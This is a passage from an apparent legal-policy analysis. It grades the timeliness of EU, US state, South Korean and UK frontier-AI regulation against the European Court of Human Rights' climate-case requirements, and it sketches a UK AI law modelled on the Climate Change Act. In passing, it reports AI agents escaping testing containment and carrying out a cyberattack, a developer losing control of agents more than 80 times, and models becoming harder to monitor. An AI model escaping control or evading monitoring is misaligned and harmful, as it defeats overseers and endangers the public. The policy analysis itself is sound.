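The European Court of Human Rights bases this wording on a case unrelated to climate change, the 2011 Romanian case *Georgel and Georgeta Stoicescu* (§ 548). A pack of stray dogs had attacked an elderly woman in Bucharest after the authorities had failed for years to control a known danger. Requirement (e) is therefore the easiest of the five to apply to AI. It also doesn't refer to any target, so each law gets the same grade on the strict and the functional reading.

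### When the clock started

Whether a government acted in good time depends on when it should have started. In the Swiss case, the Court could point to the government's own report of 2009. For frontier AI, a reasonable date is 1 November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and South Korea, declared at Bletchley Park that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments could hardly plead ignorance after that date, though they plausibly could have done so earlier.

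| Law | Adopted | Main safety duties begin | Penalties possible from | First known enforcement step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Information requests, 24 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | None known under the Act |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
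| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 2027 for missing disclosure statements, 2028 for the rest | Not yet in force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | None known |

The EU imposed the first duties, 21 months after the Bletchley summit. California introduced the first penalties 26 months after the summit, and the EU followed at 33 months. Illinois's main duties will take effect at 50 months.

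### The EU's two transition periods

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added such rules during negotiations that ended in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V began to apply a year later.

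Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension has limited importance because it excludes newer models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so neither that model nor its successors benefit. Older models can still be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them, but by late 2026 they were far behind the frontier.

The other transition period is harder to defend. For a year the duties applied, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

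Without these powers, the Commission had to rely on companies to grant it access to their models. After Anthropic's Mythos model set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, the Commission held "four to five meetings" with the company but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a different model.

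The attack on Hugging Face also happened during this year, about three weeks before the year ended. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So at least one authority knew of Anthropic's break-ins before the company announced them on 30 July.

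### The postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were mostly due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500, the reasons given in the regulation's recitals are that the technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up their authorities.

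The frontier-model duties are in a different chapter of the Act with its own starting date, which the Omnibus did not change. The reasons for the delay would not have applied to these duties, because providers can follow the Code of Practice until there is a standard, and they answer to the AI Office, which already existed.

Whether the delay still counts against the EU under (e) depends on what a complaint is about. Someone rejected for a job by a biased program could rely heavily on the delay. The legislature had set a date, companies had prepared for it, and the EU then moved it at the last moment because its own institutions and member states were behind schedule. The Court did not accept Switzerland's legislative process as an excuse for its gap (§ 561), so it would probably not accept late standards as an excuse either.

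The delay also does some permanent damage. A high-risk system placed on the market before the new date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, or from August 2030 if public authorities are meant to use it. The Omnibus therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch recruitment software that may never have to comply. Legal 500 discusses the possibility that companies might launch early for this reason.

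The delay would do much less to support a complaint about catastrophic risk. The two sets of rules overlap, since a frontier model that helps run a power grid could be part of a high-risk system. The people who depend on that grid have lost one layer of protection until December 2027, but the duty to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks has applied throughout. The EU also set fixed dates this time instead of tying them to the arrival of the standards, which is better than the Swiss promise to propose measures "in good time". The postponement counts against the EU's consistency, but only slightly for frontier AI.

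### Enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after they began, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and he describes supervision before August as very cooperative. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them three days earlier.)

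According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and the training data summaries they had failed to publish, so that number is weak evidence about frontier safety. Another set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included some of the leading developers.

On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many further incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture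 and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that information requests always come first and that investigations were possible.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model under the Act, or ordered one to change, restrict or withdraw a model. A fine within four months would have been unusually fast for the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

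But a regulator can work at its normal pace and still be too slow for the technology. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The civil-society groups whose open letter Uuk summarises also asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The rules on time limits give the Office little reason to hurry. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. That would keep a slow case from lapsing, but a fine in 2031 for a failure in 2026 would not be timely.

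Staffing is probably the tightest constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). When the AI Office opened in 2024, the plan was for about 100 people in the whole Office, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission (CursDeGuvernare, *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*). The Court accepts that authorities have limited resources and have to set priorities (§ 538). This would excuse an Office that concentrated on the five or six most capable developers and left the rest for later. It is a weaker excuse for a legislature that creates a demanding task and then funds a small team, because the legislature chooses how many staff to fund.

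The Office also faces a legal dispute about whether Chapter V covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is a bold reading of a law about models "placed on the market", and a company could contest it in court for years. It is also poorly suited to preventing accidents, because the duties to test and contain a model would begin only after containment had failed.

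### California's lost year

California could have had a frontier-AI law a year earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* attributes the veto to worries that the bill's broad scope and strict enforcement would stifle innovation.

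Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and that State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 partly to reflect their report, which recommended more transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and the law and its penalties took effect on 1 January 2026.

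No one appears to have brought a case under SB 53 so far, but California has sued a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta took OpenAI to court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that the lawsuit was the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks.

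The claims rest on older laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the court might count misleading statements to consumers separately, which could make the total much higher. The more important request is for a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, because SB 53 does not expressly let any agency demand that. OpenAI has not yet been found liable.

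A state may choose its means, so it matters little for requirement (e) that Bonta chose other laws. The lawsuit came four months after the attack was publicly disclosed, which is fast. California also had a financial reason to hold back. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

Still, prosecutors seem to have found a general consumer law more useful than SB 53, the state's first frontier-AI law, which was in force during the first big frontier-AI incident. The attorney general's office had at least prepared for such cases. In late 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

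### New York, Illinois and the threat from Washington

New York's and Illinois's frontier-AI laws did not apply to any of the incidents of 2026 and have had no effect yet. Prosecutors there, as elsewhere, do have general powers, and a coalition of state attorneys general has demanded answers from OpenAI about the July breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

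The federal government could end all three laws before they have been tested. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute, and by early December 2026 no act of Congress or court ruling appears to have displaced any of the three laws.

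Congress also looks less likely than before to override the state laws. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Reuters reports that some federal legislators want compulsory independent audits for the most powerful models. If equally strong federal rules took effect on the day the state laws lapsed, nobody would lose protection. A ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them, like the one Congress considered in 2025, would have left ten years without rules, compared with the six years that the Court criticised in Switzerland.

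### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect thirteen months later. The government then announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious rights violations.

The EU also allowed a year without fines, but it wrote the end date into the law. The Korean government promised "at least" a year and can extend it without asking the legislature, so neither companies nor the public can know when enforcement will start. A similarly open-ended Swiss promise did not satisfy the Court. However, the Korean fine is so small that suspending it changes little, and the exception for grave cases would cover the risks that matter most here. The limit on investigations does more harm, because a ministry that rarely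 investigates will not find out whether operators are assessing their risks at all.

### How this compares with the Swiss gap years

Switzerland's failures lasted from its own warning in 2009 to at least early 2024, when its targets still had a gap. None of the AI laws has as bad a record. The longest delay is in Illinois, where the main duties will start a little over four years after Bletchley. The EU and California took roughly half as long.

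Delay also usually has more lasting effects in climate policy than in AI regulation. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so each year without a target permanently uses up part of the remaining carbon budget. A year of lax AI rules that passes without a disaster usually has no lasting effect, unless a company publishes a dangerous model for download during that time, because no later law can recall it.

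However, a twelve-month gap matters more in AI, where capabilities multiply within a year, than in Swiss climate policy. OpenAI went from its High to its Critical level in cybersecurity in less time than the EU had to wait before it could impose fines.

The Swiss case counts most against New York and Illinois. The Court did not accept that a Climate Act not yet in force could make up for Switzerland's shortcomings (§ 568). By the same reasoning, these two states would get no credit in December 2026 for laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028.

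### Would earlier rules have been worse?

Governments that moved slowly can reasonably argue that nobody understood frontier models well in 2021, or even in 2024, and that a bad law can be hard to repeal. Newsom's veto message stressed the need to "get this right". The EU's history supports him up to a point. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, its AI law would have contained no provisions on the models that now cause the most concern.

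The later laws weaken this defence because they are clearly milder but not clearly better designed. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York removed a similar ban from its own law. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report within 72 hours any case in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. That requirement might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, which did not meet SB 53's threshold. Even if SB 1047 was too strict on start-ups, it is doubtful that the extra year produced a better-designed law.

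The Court's case-law doesn't support waiting for complete data either (§ 539). Governments can start with modest duties, such as reporting and outside testing, which are easy to correct if they prove wrong and produce evidence for better rules. The EU did something like this when it let experts and companies draft the Code in advance. The drafters missed the Act's May 2025 deadline by about ten weeks but finished before the duties took effect.

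So the reply excuses some delay, particularly before 2024, by a state that used the time to learn and had some protection in place meanwhile. It does not explain why the EU's duties lacked enforcement powers for a year after they were written, or why Illinois needs eighteen months before requiring documents that the same companies already publish in California.

### Grades for the fifth requirement

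No law fully meets requirement (e) as of early December 2026. The EU comes closest, since it imposed duties first, kept to its dates for frontier models and began using its powers within weeks. But those powers took effect after the first serious incidents, and the Office is thinly staffed and has so far only asked questions. The EU's rating could rise to "met" if the Commission finishes its inquiry into the incidents within months and acts on the findings.

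California also partly meets the requirement. It lost a year to the veto, and SB 53 remains unused, but the state has gone to court. South Korea only just partly meets the requirement, because its duties are in force. New York and Illinois fail for now because their laws have not taken effect. New York could reach "partly met" early in 2027 if its new office opens on time with enough staff.

| Law | Grade on both readings | Main reason |
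|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Partly met | Duties on time and requests within weeks, but a year without powers and no order or fine so far |
| California, SB 53 | Partly met | In force since January 2026; lawsuit against OpenAI, but under other laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not met | Not in force until January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not met | Frameworks and audits not required until 2028 |
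| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Partly met | In force since January 2026, but an open-ended grace period for fines and few investigations |

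## A worked case: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is a party to the Convention and home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, but it has no frontier-AI law. Because it has left the EU, it could not tell the Strasbourg Court that it was merely carrying out EU rules, so a complaint about frontier AI would test British policy directly.

### Expertise without powers

On 20 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, summarised the British approach for MPs. According to Westminster Brief, he said the government was building expertise in its AI Security Institute (AISI), developing an industry that checks AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". In practice, regulation at the point of use leaves AI to the existing regulators of each field, such as medicines or personal data. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle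 for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to AI. This arrangement can deal with a biased medical device, because medical devices already have a regulator. It is much less suited to a model that escapes from a test, because that danger arises before anyone uses the model in a regulated field.

AISI works on dangers of this kind, but it is a research organisation within a government department. The government founded it in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. By comparison, the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in the summer of 2026. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026)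 reported that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

But AISI has to ask for access to a model, whereas the EU unit can demand it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed this weakness in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Access may already have lapsed once. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI "once again" had access to major American models before their release. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI's latest evaluations followed work with the developers and the US government, so British testing may also depend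 on the US government's goodwill.

In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors, because earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little without one. AISI has far more staff, but it lacks the right of entry that the Factory Act gave those inspectors.

### The missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the idea more vaguely. The government has not introduced the bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that the consultation had been delayed, and expected the bill to be very narrow because ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government's AI update of 7 September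 2026 listed no frontier-AI bill.

A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls existing law "patchy and confused" and criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee's 20 recommendations would also give developers duties of due diligence (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The new regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026).

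The report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy, so it is good evidence that British law leaves gaps in human rights protection but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

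The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants to go much further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but that the government said it was not the right approach.

Ministers have since sounded more urgent. On 12 October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the measures he announced included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

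Around the time of the speech, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The bill had not become law by the end of November, and on 18 November the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, that bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

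On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. The announcement did not include a frontier-AI bill, and its summary of the cyber bill mentions duties for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but none for AI developers.

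### The UK against the five requirements

For requirement (a), the closest thing to an overall goal is Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Taken literally, this sets the acceptable risk of losing control at zero, which nobody can guarantee while companies are training ever more capable models. The principle is also a proposal for negotiation and contains no date or measure. The first gap on the Commons committee's list is the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds. The UK therefore fails (a) on both the strict and the functional reading. The Manchester Compact could eventually provide an international goal, as the Paris Agreement did in the climate case, but only if the G20 countries agree on something more exact than the four principles.

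The UK fails requirement (b), which calls for intermediate steps, on both readings. Developers have thresholds that apply to the models they offer in Britain. The Commons committee heard that these thresholds differ and that each company decides whether it has met its own. Unlike California, the UK has no law that makes a developer's framework binding, so British users depend on foreign law and the company's reputation.

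The UK comes closer to meeting (c), the requirement of evidence, because of AISI. AISI can test models before the public uses them, which none of the three American state laws requires any government body to do. The government also published AISI's letter of 29 November 2026 within a day. But British law does not entitle anyone to the evidence. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Voluntary promises alone do not satisfy (c), so the UK narrowly fails this requirement too.

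On (d), AISI gives the government current evidence, and the prime minister clearly reads it. But the UK has no target to update, and the government has no duty to respond when AISI's findings change. A later government could ignore or close the institute without breaking any law on frontier AI. The grade is again "not met" on both readings.

The UK also fails requirement (e), timely and consistent action. It began well by hosting the Bletchley summit and founding AISI, but by early December 2026, 37 months after the summit, it had no frontier-AI law, while the EU and California already had duties and penalties in force. The UK's wording, "wherever necessary", is even less definite than Switzerland's promise to propose measures "in good time".

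The UK therefore fails all five requirements even on the functional reading, whereas South Korea, which has one of the weaker laws, at least partly meets two. If Parliament passes the clause that Smith describes, the UK could partly meet (c), and it might also partly meet (e) once the government uses the power.

### What the Court would weigh

The Court makes an overall assessment (§ 551), and Britain's record as a whole is better than these grades suggest. Lawyers for the applicants would probably first point out that Switzerland lost even though it had a climate law with a numerical target. They would then cite the government's own statements, as the Court did when it relied on the Swiss report of 2009. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability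 to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, and that Burnham acknowledged the existing approach might not always be sufficient. After these statements, it would be hard for the government to claim that it did not know of the risk.

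The applicants would also cite *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people whose prosecutions ended without a conviction, one of whom was eleven when arrested. The Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It added that any state "claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility for striking the right balance (§ 112). The Council of Europe includes this passage in its guidance on AI.

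Britain claims a leading role in AI. In June 2026 a minister said the aim was to make it the fastest AI adopter in the G7, according to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) writes that the government also presents itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

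Marper is useful to the applicants but probably not decisive. It concerned the state's own use of a technology on particular people, whereas applicants in an AI case would complain that the state had failed to control private companies. The UK could also argue that it took its responsibility seriously by creating an institute that other countries want to learn from. Still, the passage makes it harder for the government to ask for extra time because the technology is new.

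The government's best defence is that it has chosen different means from the EU, as states are largely free to do. Its latest budget committed another £500 million to AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government could add that states have not agreed on a numerical limit for AI risk, that AISI calls its own forecast "highly uncertain", and that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Even the Commons committee accepts that these companies are outside the UK's jurisdiction.

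Some of this is persuasive, above all the lack of an agreed limit. But much of the money goes to defence against attacks. This resembles adaptation to climate change, which the Court treats as a supplement to cutting emissions, not a replacement. Foreign control of the technology is also only a partial excuse, because the UK can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, even if it can do little about one that anybody can download.

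The applicants would therefore probably lose an argument based only on (a) and (b). They would have a better chance under the older duty to regulate and supervise dangerous activities. Criminal law and negligence claims mostly operate after the damage, and no British official has a specific statutory power to demand access to a frontier model or halt its release. The Court might well accept AISI and the pending bill as a reasonable start if no serious harm had yet occurred, but it would be much less likely to do so after a serious accident that such a power could have prevented.

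### Getting a case that far

A claimant would have to start in the British courts, where the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach Convention rights. But under section 6(6), failing to introduce a proposal for legislation in Parliament does not count as an unlawful act. Judges can declare an existing statute incompatible with the Convention, but this does not help much when the complaint is that there is no statute.

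In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). That answer does not help someone whose complaint is the lack of a frontier-AI bill. The claimant could instead challenge how ministers or regulators use their existing powers, but British judges would probably be cautious. In 2021 the High Court refused the campaign group Plan B Earth permission to challenge the government's climate policy, and *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* cites the case as an example of the sceptical view that such questions should be left to elected governments.

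Section 6(6) does not bind the Strasbourg Court, which can find that a state's failure to legislate breaches the Convention. Applicants only have to exhaust remedies that are effective, so the lack of a British remedy might let them apply to Strasbourg sooner. A cautious lawyer would still try the British courts first, because the Strasbourg Court could otherwise reject the complaint without considering its merits.

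Standing would be harder to establish. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* derives four conditions from the Court's environmental cases: the harm must be severe, affect the applicant with particular intensity, do so directly and specifically, and be close in time. In one Swedish case, the Court found that noise and light reflections from wind turbines were not serious enough. A future AI catastrophe would be severe enough, but an ordinary British resident could hardly show that it was imminent or threatened them more than anyone else. An association could avoid part of this problem only if the Court extended its relaxed standing rule for climate cases to AI.

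Someone who had already suffered harm would have a better chance. In late November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions took services offline because of a cyberattack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. A disabled person who lost essential support because of such an attack could point to a specific and immediate effect. They would still have to show that the harm was severe enough and that better regulation of AI developers would have had a real prospect of preventing it. If the attackers used a freely downloadable foreign model, or if the department had neglected its own security, the complaint would be mainly about cyber defence.

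Causation is another difficulty. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* calls the Court's approach to it in the Swiss case highly novel, since Switzerland alone could not noticeably change the applicants' situation. Applicants in an AI case might rely less on that approach, because a single regulator could sometimes prevent a particular accident. But before an accident had happened, it would be difficult to prove which one the missing law would prevent.

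### The Climate Change Act 2008

The UK's Climate Change Act, passed in 2008, is much like the statute paragraph 550 describes and predates the Court's list by more than fifteen years. It originally required the government to cut emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament approved an order raising this target to net zero.

The Act divides the path into five-year carbon budgets, which the government must set more than eleven years before each period begins. The first budget, for 2008 to 2012, was 3,018 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and the sixth, for 2033 to 2037, is 965 million. The annual average falls 68%, from about 604 to 193 million tonnes, even though the sixth budget includes international aviation and shipping and the first did not. Eckes would probably object that the budgets are based on a path to net zero rather than a fair share of what the world may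 still emit, but the Committee of Ministers has accepted a looser calculation from Switzerland.

The government must publish emissions figures every year. The independent Climate Change Committee reports on progress by 30 June, and ministers must reply by 15 October. The Act also lets ministers change the 2050 target after significant developments in climate science, once they have obtained the committee's advice. The move to net zero followed the committee's advice, which drew on the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

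The Act therefore meets (a) to (d) on both readings. Requirement (e) is less certain. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting later ones were unlawful. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to reach the country's 2030 target. "Partly met" seems a fair rating for (e), because the government has carried out the Act unevenly.

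The campaigners won these rulings by relying on the Climate Change Act itself, so they did not have to prove that anyone was the victim of a human rights violation, and section 6(6) was no obstacle. The rulings required ministers to write new plans. An AI law with similar duties would allow British courts to enforce them long before a case reached Strasbourg.

### An AI law built the same way

| Requirement | UK frontier-AI policy | Climate Change Act 2008 | Equivalent in an AI law |
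|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Overall goal | Not met | Met: net zero by 2050 | A ceiling on the yearly risk of catastrophe from models available in the UK, with dates for lowering it |
| (b) Intermediate targets | Not met | Met: five-year carbon budgets | Minimum safeguards for each level of capability, which the government sets before any model reaches that level |
| (c) Evidence of compliance | Not met | Met: yearly figures and independent progress reports | A published risk estimate and an independent progress report every six months |
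| (d) Updating | Not met | Met: targets can change with the science, after independent advice | A duty to review the ceiling and safeguards when the independent body reports a significant change |
| (e) Timely and consistent action | Not met | Partly met: three budgets met, two plans unlawful | Fixed starting dates and a duty to publish a plan that courts can review |

The ceiling should apply to each year separately. Carbon budgets can cover five years because carbon dioxide accumulates, so a tonne saved this year allows another to be emitted later. Risk is different. Suppose the law allowed a total risk of 0.25% over five years, and the government kept it to 0.01% in each of the first four. The law would then permit a risk of 0.21%, or about 1 in 480, in the fifth year, even though the earlier caution would do nothing to protect people in that year.

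The first ceiling would have to be provisional, and the risk estimate would have to be a wide range. A minister could comply on paper by accepting an optimistic estimate, so the body that produces it must be independent. AISI has the expertise but would need a different legal position, because it belongs to a government that also wants Britain to adopt AI faster than the rest of the G7. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, is a separate body with its own statutory duties. Alternatively, AISI could remain the government's laboratory and supply its findings to a new committee.

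The Act's carbon budgets bind ministers, not companies, so copying it alone would not be enough. Other rules, such as carbon pricing, make businesses cut their emissions. An AI law would also need to give a regulator access to models and the power to stop a release, and require developers to report incidents and near misses. The Commons committee has proposed much of this, and wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. Turning that decision into a figure that ministers are legally bound to meet would be a further step.
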